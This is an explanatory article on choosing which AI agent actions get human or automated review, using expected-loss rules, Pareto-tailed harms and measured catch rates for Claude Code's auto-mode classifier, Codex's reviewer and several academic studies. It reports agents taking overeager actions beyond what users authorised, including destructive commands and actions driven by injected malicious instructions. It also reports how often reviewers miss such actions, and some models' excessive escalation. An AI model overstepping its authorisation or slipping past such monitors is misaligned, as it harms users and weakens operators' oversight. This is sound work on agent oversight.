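# Setting review thresholds when harms from automated actions are heavy-tailed

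## What a review threshold is and when harms are heavy-tailed

A review threshold separates the actions an automated system may carry out immediately from those that a person or a second program checks first. Operators need one because automated systems now act faster than anyone can check them. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, have widened the gap. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, with agents responsible for more than 80% of the rise, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

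An operator who cannot review every action has to let most of them through unread and check the rest. Checking whatever looks most likely to go wrong works well enough when harms are of roughly similar size. It can fail badly when most harms are trivial and a very few are ruinous, because a class of actions that almost never does harm may then account for most of the money lost.

### How operators sort actions into tiers

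A *tier* is a class of actions that all get the same treatment. Two tiers are enough for what follows. Low-tier actions run without review, and high-tier actions wait for review.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. In its *auto mode*, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides which actions to approve in place of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode on every subscription plan.

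The classifier reviews only some actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a fixed order of checks that Claude Code applies to each action, and the first match decides the outcome. Claude Code first applies the user's rules to allow, question or forbid actions. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project. The classifier reviews the rest: most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and tries another way to do the job.

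The reasons for this order, which appear in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, mostly concern how much damage an action could do. A tool that only reads cannot change anything. A developer can inspect edits inside the project afterwards through version control, the software that records every change to the code, and skipping the classifier saves a delay on each of them. The exceptions follow the same logic. Writes to certain protected files, Claude Code's own configuration among them, go to the classifier even when the files lie inside the project. And when a session enters auto mode, the program suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as a rule that allows every Python command, since it would carry the most destructive commands straight past the classifier. (Anthropic counts reads and project edits as separate tiers. Both run without review, so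 in the terms used here they make up one low tier.)

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a *sandbox* to determine which actions need review. The sandbox is an environment that limits which folders the agent can write to and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI (2026) says the aim is to let everyday low-risk actions proceed without friction and to stop riskier ones for review. Codex works without interruption within the sandbox's limits, but it must request approval to go beyond them, for instance to contact a blocked network address or edit a file outside the permitted folders. If the feature documented in *Auto-review* is on, a separate reviewing agent answers that request instead of the user.

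Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published a snapshot of how the traffic inside OpenAI divides:

| What happened | Actions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox and ran without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which denied them | 7 |

The reviewer handled 720 actions and refused seven, or about 1%. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In this illustrative snapshot, about 93% of actions sit in the low tier and review changes the course of fewer than one action in a thousand, though the ratios vary with the task and the sandbox configuration. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent may do something inside the sandbox that the reviewer never examines. Any low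 tier carries this risk, and how serious it is depends on what the 9,280 actions could do.

Both products sort mainly by the kind of action. The alternative is a *risk score*, a number that the operator computes for each action before it runs, to rank actions by danger. Meta uses one called the Diff Risk Score, in which a machine-learning model estimates how likely a code change is to cause trouble, chiefly an incident in the live service. Meta expresses the threshold as a percentile of that score. By default, a change written by a person qualifies for automated review only if it ranks among the safest 5%. Changes from AI tools can go in without human review up to the 20th percentile, or up to the 50th if they come from an automated job with a clean record. Changes must also pass several other checks. The threshold is a single number that each organisation inside Meta can adjust.

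A score of this sort estimates how *likely* trouble is. How much the trouble would cost is a separate quantity.

### Probability, severity and expected loss

The *harm probability*, p, is the chance that an action does harm if nobody reviews it. *Severity* is the size of the loss if harm occurs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 that the company used to grade the severity of a set of flagged Claude Code sessions. Overwriting a scratch file rates 0, deleting rows from a live production database rates 7, and leaking a company's entire source code rates 10. The scale is a sensible way to rank harms, but it doesn't specify how many times worse a 10 is than a 7. An operator needs that ratio to set a threshold, because the calculation weighs the size of a loss against its chance. Severity here is therefore in dollars.

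The *mean harm*, m, is the average severity. The *expected loss per action* is the average loss from letting one action run unreviewed, and it equals the harm probability times the mean harm, p × m. If 5% of actions in a class do harm and the average harm costs $2,000, the expected loss per action is $100.

The *review cost*, c, is the total for one review of the reviewer's time, the delay, and the value of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks. The *catch rate*, q, is the share of harmful actions that a review stops. It is below 1 for every carefully measured reviewer, human or machine.

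The weak point in this list is m, because very different sets of harms can have the same average. A hundred harms of $2,000 each have a mean of $2,000, and so do ninety-nine harms of $1,000 and one of $101,000. In the second case, the largest harm makes up about half the total, and someone who had seen only the other ninety-nine would estimate the mean at $1,000, half its true value.

### The Pareto law and the tail index

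Losses are *heavy-tailed* when large values become rare so slowly that a few of them can make up most of the total. They are usually compared with losses that follow an exponential law, where the probability of exceeding a given loss falls by the same factor with each fixed increase in that loss. Suppose harms start at $1,000 and half of them exceed $2,000. Under an exponential law, a quarter exceed $3,000, an eighth exceed $4,000, and the chance of a harm above $1 million is less than 1 in 10^300, which an operator can safely ignore.

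Now suppose that the probability of exceeding a given loss halves each time the loss *doubles*, rather than with every extra $1,000. Half of the harms still exceed $2,000. A quarter exceed $4,000, an eighth exceed $8,000, and one in a thousand exceeds $1 million. The median harm is the same under both laws, but large harms are vastly more likely under the second.

The doubling rule is a case of the Pareto law, the most widely used model of heavy-tailed losses. In the form that Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give, the chance that a loss X is larger than some amount x is

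P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ.

Here θ (theta) is the smallest possible loss, and α (alpha) is the *tail index*, the exponent that determines how fast large losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. Other distributions, such as the log-normal, are also heavy-tailed, but the Pareto distribution has the advantage that a single number controls the tail.

The easiest way to read α is to ask what happens when the loss grows tenfold. The chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of 10^α:

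- At α = 3, a loss ten times as large is 1,000 times as rare. Big losses exist on paper and hardly matter.
- At α = 1.5, it is about 32 times as rare. The mean is finite but the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite, so an average of past losses settles down slowly and jumps whenever a big one arrives.
- At α = 1.1, it is about 13 times as rare. Rarity still outruns size, though only just.
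- At α = 0.7, it is about 5 times as rare. Losses grow faster than their probability shrinks, and the mean is infinite.

### Why the mean can be infinite, and what a cap does

We can see how the mean loss can be infinite by splitting the possible losses into tenfold bands: $1,000 to $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, and so on. Each band's contribution to the mean is roughly the size of its losses times their probability. Going up one band multiplies the size by 10 and divides the probability by 10^α, so the contribution changes by a factor of 10^(1−α).

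At α = 3, each band adds one hundredth as much to the mean as the one below it, so everything above the lowest bands is negligible. At α = 1.1, each band adds about 0.79 times as much as the one below it, and contributions shrink so slowly that bands far above any ordinary loss still count. At α = 1 and θ = $1,000, every band adds the same $2,303, and since there is no highest band, the mean is infinite. At α = 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it.

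Even simple distributions can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang point out that if U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. (It follows the Pareto law with θ = 1 and α = 1.) Any list of past losses has a finite average, even if the distribution's mean is infinite. When α is 1 or less, that average never settles and tends to climb as the list grows.

No firm can lose an infinite amount of money, so we set a *loss cap*, M, which is the largest loss that one action can cause. Any harm that the Pareto law would put above M costs M. With a cap there is a highest band, and the mean is finite at every tail index.

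The cap does not remove the difficulty, however. If α is 1 or less, the bands just below the cap contribute at least as much to the mean as any other band, so the mean depends heavily on the choice of cap. With θ = $1,000 and M = $1 billion, raising M tenfold roughly doubles the mean at α = 0.7. It adds about 6% at α = 1.1 and far less than a cent at α = 3. Few firms have seen their worst possible loss, so M is usually a guess, which makes the mean highly uncertain at α = 0.7. Chen and Wang defend models with infinite means partly because bounding them can produce varying or even misleading answers. Such models also often fit the data better, including for several kinds of catastrophe and operational loss.

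### The running example

The rest of the text uses an invented firm, with invented figures, as an example. The firm's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a month. The firm uses a risk score to select 1% of these actions for review and lets the rest run.

| | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Runs without review | Waits for a review |
| Actions a month | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm probability, p | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
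| Harms a month if nobody reviews | 99 | 500 |
| Severity | Pareto law from θ = $1,000, with cap M = $1 billion | Mean harm m = $2,000 |

A review costs c = $5 and catches a share q = 0.8 of the harms in either tier, whatever their size. At the current threshold, reviewers therefore stop 400 of the 500 high-tier harms each month. The other 100 get through, which is about as many as the low tier produces. The only figure the firm does not know is the low tier's tail index, so the example uses values of 3, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7 in turn.

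Judged by how often harm occurs, this threshold looks well placed, because a high-tier action is 500 times as likely to do harm as a low-tier one. The median low-tier harm is also modest at every tail index. Setting (θ/x)^α equal to one half gives the median, x = θ × 2^(1/α), which is the loss that half of all harms exceed. The other columns come from the same formula.

| Tail index α | Median harm | One harm in ten exceeds | Share of harms above $1 million | Average wait for one in the low tier |
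|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,260 | $2,154 | 1 in 1 billion | about 840,000 years |
| 1.5 | $1,587 | $4,642 | 1 in 31,623 | about 27 years |
| 1.1 | $1,878 | $8,111 | 1 in 1,995 | about 20 months |
| 0.7 | $2,692 | $26,827 | 1 in 126 | about 39 days |

The median loss rises only from $1,260 with the lightest tail to $2,692 with the heaviest, but the wait for a million-dollar loss falls from longer than the human species has existed to little more than a month. A manager who judged the low tier by its ordinary incidents would see little difference among the four cases, since each produces a loss of one or two thousand dollars about three times a day. At α = 1.5, that manager could work there for most of a career before seeing a million-dollar loss.

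## Working out when one action is worth reviewing

A review is worth doing if it prevents more loss on average than it costs. Checking this for a single action requires four numbers: the harm probability p, the mean harm m, the review cost c and the catch rate q.

### The break-even rule

If the operator lets the action run, the average loss is p × m. If a reviewer checks it first, the operator pays c whatever happens. The reviewer also misses a share 1 − q of harmful actions, so an average loss of (1 − q) × p × m remains. Reviewing is the cheaper choice when

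c + (1 − q) × p × m < p × m.

Subtracting (1 − q) × p × m from both sides leaves the break-even rule:

q × p × m > c.

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. Dividing both sides by q, we find that an action is worth reviewing when its expected loss exceeds c/q. For the invented firm, that threshold is $5/0.8, or $6.25.

Review is easily worthwhile in the firm's high tier. The expected loss per action is $100, so each $5 review prevents $80 of loss, and the 10,000 reviews save $750,000 a month after their cost. In the low tier, p is 1 in 10,000, so a review breaks even at a mean harm of $62,500. The median low-tier harm is under $3,000 at every tail index in the example, but the mean could be above or below $62,500, depending on the tail.

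A needless review wastes at most c, here $5, but skipping a worthwhile review costs q × p × m − c, which can be any amount. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a forum post about when to act on a warning sign, illustrates this asymmetry by simulating alarm thresholds based on odds of disaster that were wrong by a factor of 20 in either direction. With the distributions chosen, underestimating the odds could do much more damage than overestimating them, especially when the disaster was very unlikely and very severe.

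The break-even rule minimises the average total cost. If a single loss could bankrupt a firm, the firm has reason to review more actions than the rule requires. A firm with too few reviewers will have to skip some actions that qualify for review under the rule.

### What belongs in the review cost

The cost of the reviewer's time can be a person's wages or the computing bill for a second model, and the delay includes time the action spends in the queue. The cost of blocking good actions is easier to forget. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that annoys a customer by refusing a legitimate card payment, and puts the cost at $20. Multiplying such a figure by the share of good actions that reviewers block gives the cost per review. If they block one good action in a hundred and each costs $100 to put right, this adds about $1 to the cost of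 every review.

Harms that the reviewer misses do not belong in c, because they are already counted in (1 − q) × p × m. Money already spent on building the review system does not belong in c either, because one more review doesn't change that amount.

Elkan also warns against measuring outcomes against different baselines. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Suppose one bank has one customer for each of the four possible outcomes. It earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. A second bank lends to four customers who all repay, and earns 4. The banks are 8 apart in cash but only 6 apart by the table's costs, because the table includes the profit lost by refusing a good customer but leaves out the profit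 earned by accepting one.

Elkan's remedy is to measure everything from the position before the decision. For an agent's action, m is then the damage done relative to that position, and should not include the benefit the action would have brought had it gone well.

### Chow's reject option and its descendants

The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that reads printed characters can either identify a character or reject it. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate it as rejecting a case when the most probable answer has a probability below a threshold t, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. If a rejection is 0.2 times as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when its answer is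 at least 80% likely to be correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this figure to point out that once the probability is known to exceed 80%, its exact value doesn't affect the decision.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, in which the machine rejects a case when the expected loss is at least the cost of rejection, or p × m ≥ c in the symbols used here. The rule has no catch rate because the model uses a fixed cost for rejection and leaves out what happens to the case afterwards.

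In Elkan's version, the two kinds of mistake can have different costs. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less likely possibility is true. If correct decisions cost nothing, the alarm should go off when the probability of a real problem reaches the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $980, that threshold is 2%.

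DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to language-model agents. Their agent makes a prediction, estimates its chance of being right, and then either acts on the prediction or escalates the case to a person. Escalating costs a fixed amount of labour, and acting on a wrong prediction costs a larger fixed amount. The agent should therefore escalate when its confidence is below

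1 − (labour cost / error cost).

This is the break-even rule with a perfect reviewer (q = 1), written in terms of the chance of being right, 1 − p. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 75%.

### Where eight models drew the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tested where models set this threshold without being told the costs. They gave eight models four prediction tasks built from records of real human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint and the hint's accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

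The researchers varied the accuracy given in the hint to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below, calculated by inverting their formula, shows how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
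| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

If a model's threshold is over 100%, the fitted line predicts that it would escalate more than half its cases even if the hint were always right. Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger of the two Qwen models was the more cautious, but so was the smaller of the two GPT-5 models. Newer models have since surpassed all eight, so the spread matters more than the individual figures. An operator who lets an agent decide when to ask for help gets that agent's default threshold, which may be unrelated to the operator's costs.

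The researchers next told two of the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation. They measured how often the models' decisions matched the 75% threshold.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen until the model also had room to reason. It helped GPT-5-mini on its own, and more in combination.

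Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1. The trained model was almost always right, even on the film task, which they had left out of training. But when they removed the hint on two of the tasks, it was right only about 84% of the time, because it made up an accuracy figure and then did correct arithmetic with it.

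So a model can learn the rule easily enough, but estimating the probability that goes into it is harder. Without a hint, the models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 66% of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular groups of cases ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Errors of that size would make the rule useless at the stakes in the running example. With m = $2,000, c = $5 and q = 0.8, the break-even harm probability is about 0.31%, so an agent should escalate unless it is at least 99.7% sure that the action is harmless. In the fine-tuning experiment, errors cost at most 50 times as much as an escalation, which corresponds to a threshold of 98%.

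### Errors that remain after review

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a condition that drops the perfect reviewer. The setting is software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a misplaced decimal point can turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Let r be the chance that a field is still wrong after review. In the notation used here, review pays when

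p > r + c/m.

If reviewers remove a fixed share q of the errors, then r = (1 − q) × p, and the condition becomes q × p × m > c again. The two conditions differ if r can't fall below some minimum. Suppose reviewers sometimes mistype a correction, and so leave one field in a thousand wrong no matter how good the original reading was. Reviewing a field with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error then makes an error more likely, so it isn't worth doing however high the stakes are.

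This matters for rare, enormous harms, because under the catch-rate version a large enough m always justifies a review. That version fits when reviewers can only approve or block an agent's action, since they can't introduce a new harmful action and c already includes the loss from blocking good ones. A reviewer who rewrites the action can make it worse, so Lonkar's version is safer in that case. Lonkar's paper is purely theoretical and offers no data on how large r is.

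### When losses differ in size

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume known, fixed costs, and list this assumption as a limitation. If every harm costs the same, an operator needs only a probability threshold, but choosing that threshold implicitly assumes a loss size. The break-even probability is c/(q × m), so with c = $5 and q = 0.8, it is 0.625% for a fixed loss of $1,000 and 0.00625% for one of $100,000.

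Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show where reviews go if all errors count equally. They take a system that sorts cases into two classes, assume perfect reviewers and aim for the most correct decisions. The best use of a limited number of reviews is then on the cases with probabilities nearest 50%, where the system is most likely to be wrong. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster would be close to the back of the queue. (They note that their method can also give different errors different weights, but do not pursue it.)

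Now let m differ between two kinds of action, file edits and permission changes.

| | File edits | Permission changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability, p | 2% | 0.01% |
| Mean harm, m | $50 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss per action, p × m | $1 | $20 |
| Loss one review prevents, q × p × m | $0.80 | $16 |
| Net result of a $5 review | −$4.20 | +$11 |
| Break-even harm probability | 12.5% | 0.003% |

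File edits are 200 times as likely as permission changes to do harm, but only the permission changes are worth reviewing. With 1,000 of each, reviewing only the permission changes gains $11,000. No cutoff on probability can select them alone, because any cutoff low enough to include them also includes the file edits, which reduces the net gain to $6,800. A cutoff of 1% selects only the file edits and loses $4,200, and a cutoff above 2% selects nothing.

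Elkan's card example has the same structure, but the loss depends on the size of the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was not. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%.

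The bank knows the size of each payment in advance, but an operator seldom knows what an agent's action could cost. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes work with Zadrozny on this harder problem, which requires estimating both the cost and the probability for each new case.

### When a single cutoff is enough

A single cutoff on a risk score is optimal when every review has the same cost, c, and the loss a review prevents, q × p × m, rises with the score. The cutoff is the score at which the loss prevented overtakes c, and the actions worth reviewing are exactly those above it. If the review cost also varies, q × p × m − c must rise with the score instead.

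A score that estimates only probability can still meet this condition if all harms are about the same size, or if the likelier harms are also larger. It can also meet the condition if m falls as p rises, provided that m falls more slowly and q stays the same. The two kinds of action above break the condition badly, because p rises 200-fold from permission changes to file edits while m falls 4,000-fold. An uneven catch rate can also break it, if reviewers are much worse at spotting the harms that score highest.

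Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove a closely related result for a model that shares its work with human experts. For any given model, the best policy is to send a case to the human if the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a single cutoff. In the terms used here, the model's loss is p × m and the loss after review is (1 − q) × p × m, so the difference is q × p × m. Their cutoff is zero when human time is free and unlimited, and can rise when only a certain share of cases can go to a person. In practice nobody knows either loss before the case is decided, so they train a second model to predict which cases should go to the human.

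An operator whose score measures only probability can account for harm in two ways. The first is to multiply each action's probability by its estimated mean harm, m, and review every action for which the result exceeds c/q, which is $6.25 for the invented firm. The second is to keep the probability score and set a separate cutoff, c/(q × m), for each kind of action. With the same estimates, both methods select the same actions. Claude Code and Codex, which sort actions mainly by what they could affect, use a rough form of the second method. Meta's Diff Risk Score mostly measures likelihood, so a single percentile cutoff suits an organisation within Meta only if its more likely incidents are not also much less harmful.

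## Measuring what a review costs and how often it catches harm

The invented firm's break-even point of $6.25 is c/q, its assumed review cost of $5 divided by its assumed catch rate of 0.8. An operator can measure both. Published catch rates range from about 5% to 99%, depending on who or what does the reviewing and which harms the test includes. At the same review cost, a catch rate one tenth as high means the expected loss must be ten times as large to justify a review.

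### How often people catch a harmful action

An operator can't work out the catch rate q from approval records alone, because they don't show which actions were harmful. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The approval rate would be the same whether users refused every harmful action and nothing else, or refused 3% of prompts at random. Anthropic suspects that users approve prompts reflexively, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The surest way for an operator to know which actions are harmful, and so measure q, is to plant harmful actions among those under review.

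In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often human reviewers catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

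The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, the 13.6% has a sampling error of only about two percentage points either way. The test environment is a more serious concern, because developers whose own databases are at stake may read more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably get past even more people.

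Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (7 or more on the company's ten-point scale) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

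These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's result, but we can't calculate a catch rate from it because nobody counted the harmful actions that reviewers stopped.

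People did much better in two smaller studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the approval screen showed. Some requests, such as sending a file to an approved auditor, looked harmless on their own and were unsafe only because the agent had earlier filled the file with data the user wanted kept private.

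| Study and approval screen | Harmful actions in the test | Caught | Good actions refused | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt | 1 per session | 13.6% | not given | not given |
| Yan, plain-language prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 8 seconds (mean) |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds (median) |
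| The same, with exact details of the action | 6 of 12 | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The studies differ in their participants, their harms and their screens, so no single factor explains the spread in their results. One plausible factor is how common the harmful actions were. Reviewers have reason to stay alert when half the requests are unsafe, but only one action in 20 is harmful in the firm's high tier, and one in 10,000 in its low tier. A test with so many unsafe requests therefore probably overstates how often the firm's reviewers would catch harm. The firm's assumed q of 0.8 is higher than any rate in the table.

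An operator can use Anthropic's method with its own reviewers by planting harmless copies of dangerous requests at a realistic frequency. About 250 planted requests would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 80% to within five percentage points.

### How often automated reviewers catch one

In Anthropic's first published test of the classifier, from March 2026, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real, ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

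Seventeen per cent of 52 cases is only nine misses, too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The usual 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%, which corresponds to a catch rate of roughly 70% to 92%. If the true miss rate were 8%, nine or more misses would occur only about one time in 40, and if it were 30%, nine or fewer would be about equally unlikely.

Uncertainty about the catch rate has little effect on the threshold. A check that costs 2 cents breaks even at an expected harm of 2.9 cents if it catches 70% of harmful actions, and 2.2 cents if it catches 92%. But the harm that remains after review is almost four times as great at the lower catch rate.

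The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not consented to the agent overwriting the code's shared history.

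OpenAI's figures for Codex come from synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in what the agent read, which aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When they added other attacks, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, the second rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed the attacks it missed mostly because the harm wasn't serious enough. If so, it stops a larger share of losses than of harmful actions, and the share of losses is what matters when a few harms make up most of the total. On a further benchmark the rate was 96.1%, but a whole run counted as caught if the reviewer would have denied any action in it.

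Both companies tested their own products. Results from independent tests have been worse, though the cases were also harder. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that overstepped that scope (95% interval 74% to 87%). More than a third of all the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Of the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and don't consider the two results contradictory. A catch rate for the whole system has to count harms that never reach a reviewer as misses.

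Some harms don't show in the text a reviewer reads. The same command to clear out old build files can delete only those files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script it runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, an approver that runs each command in an isolated container and reads a short report of its effects before deciding. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool hid something destructive, each paired with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1% of the twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. Better evidence can therefore raise q and reduce false alarms at the same time. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study also caught more harm with better evidence, but they refused slightly more good requests.

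### Putting a price on a review

Reviewer time is the easy part of c to estimate. At an assumed wage of $1 a minute, the decisions in the table above cost between 13 and 64 cents each. The calculation needs the mean time, but Hossain and colleagues give medians, which understate the cost if a few decisions take very long. The firm's $5 would pay for five minutes of review, or for a much shorter review with money left for the other costs.

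Wrongly blocked actions can easily cost more than the reviewer's time. To compare the short description with the summary of consequences, we can assume that each wrongly blocked action costs $20 to fix.

| | Short description | Consequence summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time | $0.27 | $0.55 |
| Good actions refused, at $20 each | $1.67 | $2.83 |
| Review cost, c | $1.94 | $3.39 |
| Catch rate, q | 0.45 | 0.758 |
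| Break-even expected loss, c/q | $4.31 | $4.47 |
| Net saving on an action with an expected loss of $100 | $43 | $72 |

The two screens have almost the same break-even point, but the better one saves two-thirds more on a dangerous action. An operator choosing between two kinds of review therefore has to compare their net savings, q × p × m − c, rather than their break-even points.

Automated checks are far cheaper. Wu and colleagues measured a model cost of $0.019 per task for Caper, with a median wait of 3.2 seconds per approval. A task usually involves several approvals, so 2 cents per check is a cautious assumption for the computing cost. False alarms could add to the total. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured, a wrong block that costs $5 of someone's time would add an average of 2 cents per check. Anthropic says a wrong block usually leads to one retry by the agent, which would add almost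 nothing.

### One boundary for a cheap check, another for a person

Putting the measured catch rates into c/q moves the threshold a long way.

| Reviewer | Review cost, c | Catch rate, q | Break-even expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, as assumed for the firm | $5 | 0.80 | $6.25 |
| Tester early in a session | $5 | 0.17 | $29 |
| Average tester | $5 | 0.136 | $37 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | $5 | 0.05 | $100 |
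| Automated check | $0.02 | 0.89 | 2.2 cents |

The expected loss from a high-tier action at the firm is $100. If the firm's reviewers were no better than the average tester, its 10,000 monthly reviews would save $86,000 after costs, instead of $750,000. If they performed like testers after 50 prompts, the reviews would save barely more than they cost.

At 2 cents per action, the firm could use the classifier to check its whole low tier. No low-tier harm costs less than $1,000, so with p at 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is at least 10 cents per action, whatever the tail index. That is well above the 2.2 cents needed to justify the check. Checking all 990,000 actions would cost $19,800 a month. The case for doing so assumes that the classifier would catch 89% of low-tier harms too, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that wrong blocks are cheap. There would be about 4,000 a month, and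 if each cost more than about $17, the check might no longer pay for itself.

An operator can therefore set a low threshold above which actions get an automated check and a higher one above which a person reviews them too. Setting the higher threshold at $37 would be a mistake, because the automated check has already removed most of the loss by the time the person sees the action. The higher threshold should depend on how many of the remaining harms the person would catch.

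Anthropic's study allows a rough estimate of when human review is worth adding after a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Human review would therefore catch an additional 0.57% of dangerous commands, so a $5 review would pay for itself only when the expected loss before any review exceeded about $880. Since the estimate rests on six cases, the true threshold could be anywhere from $400 to $2,400. The threshold also depends on the reviewer's skill. If a reviewer caught 76% of what the classifier missed, a $5 review would be worthwhile for any action with an expected loss above $60. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

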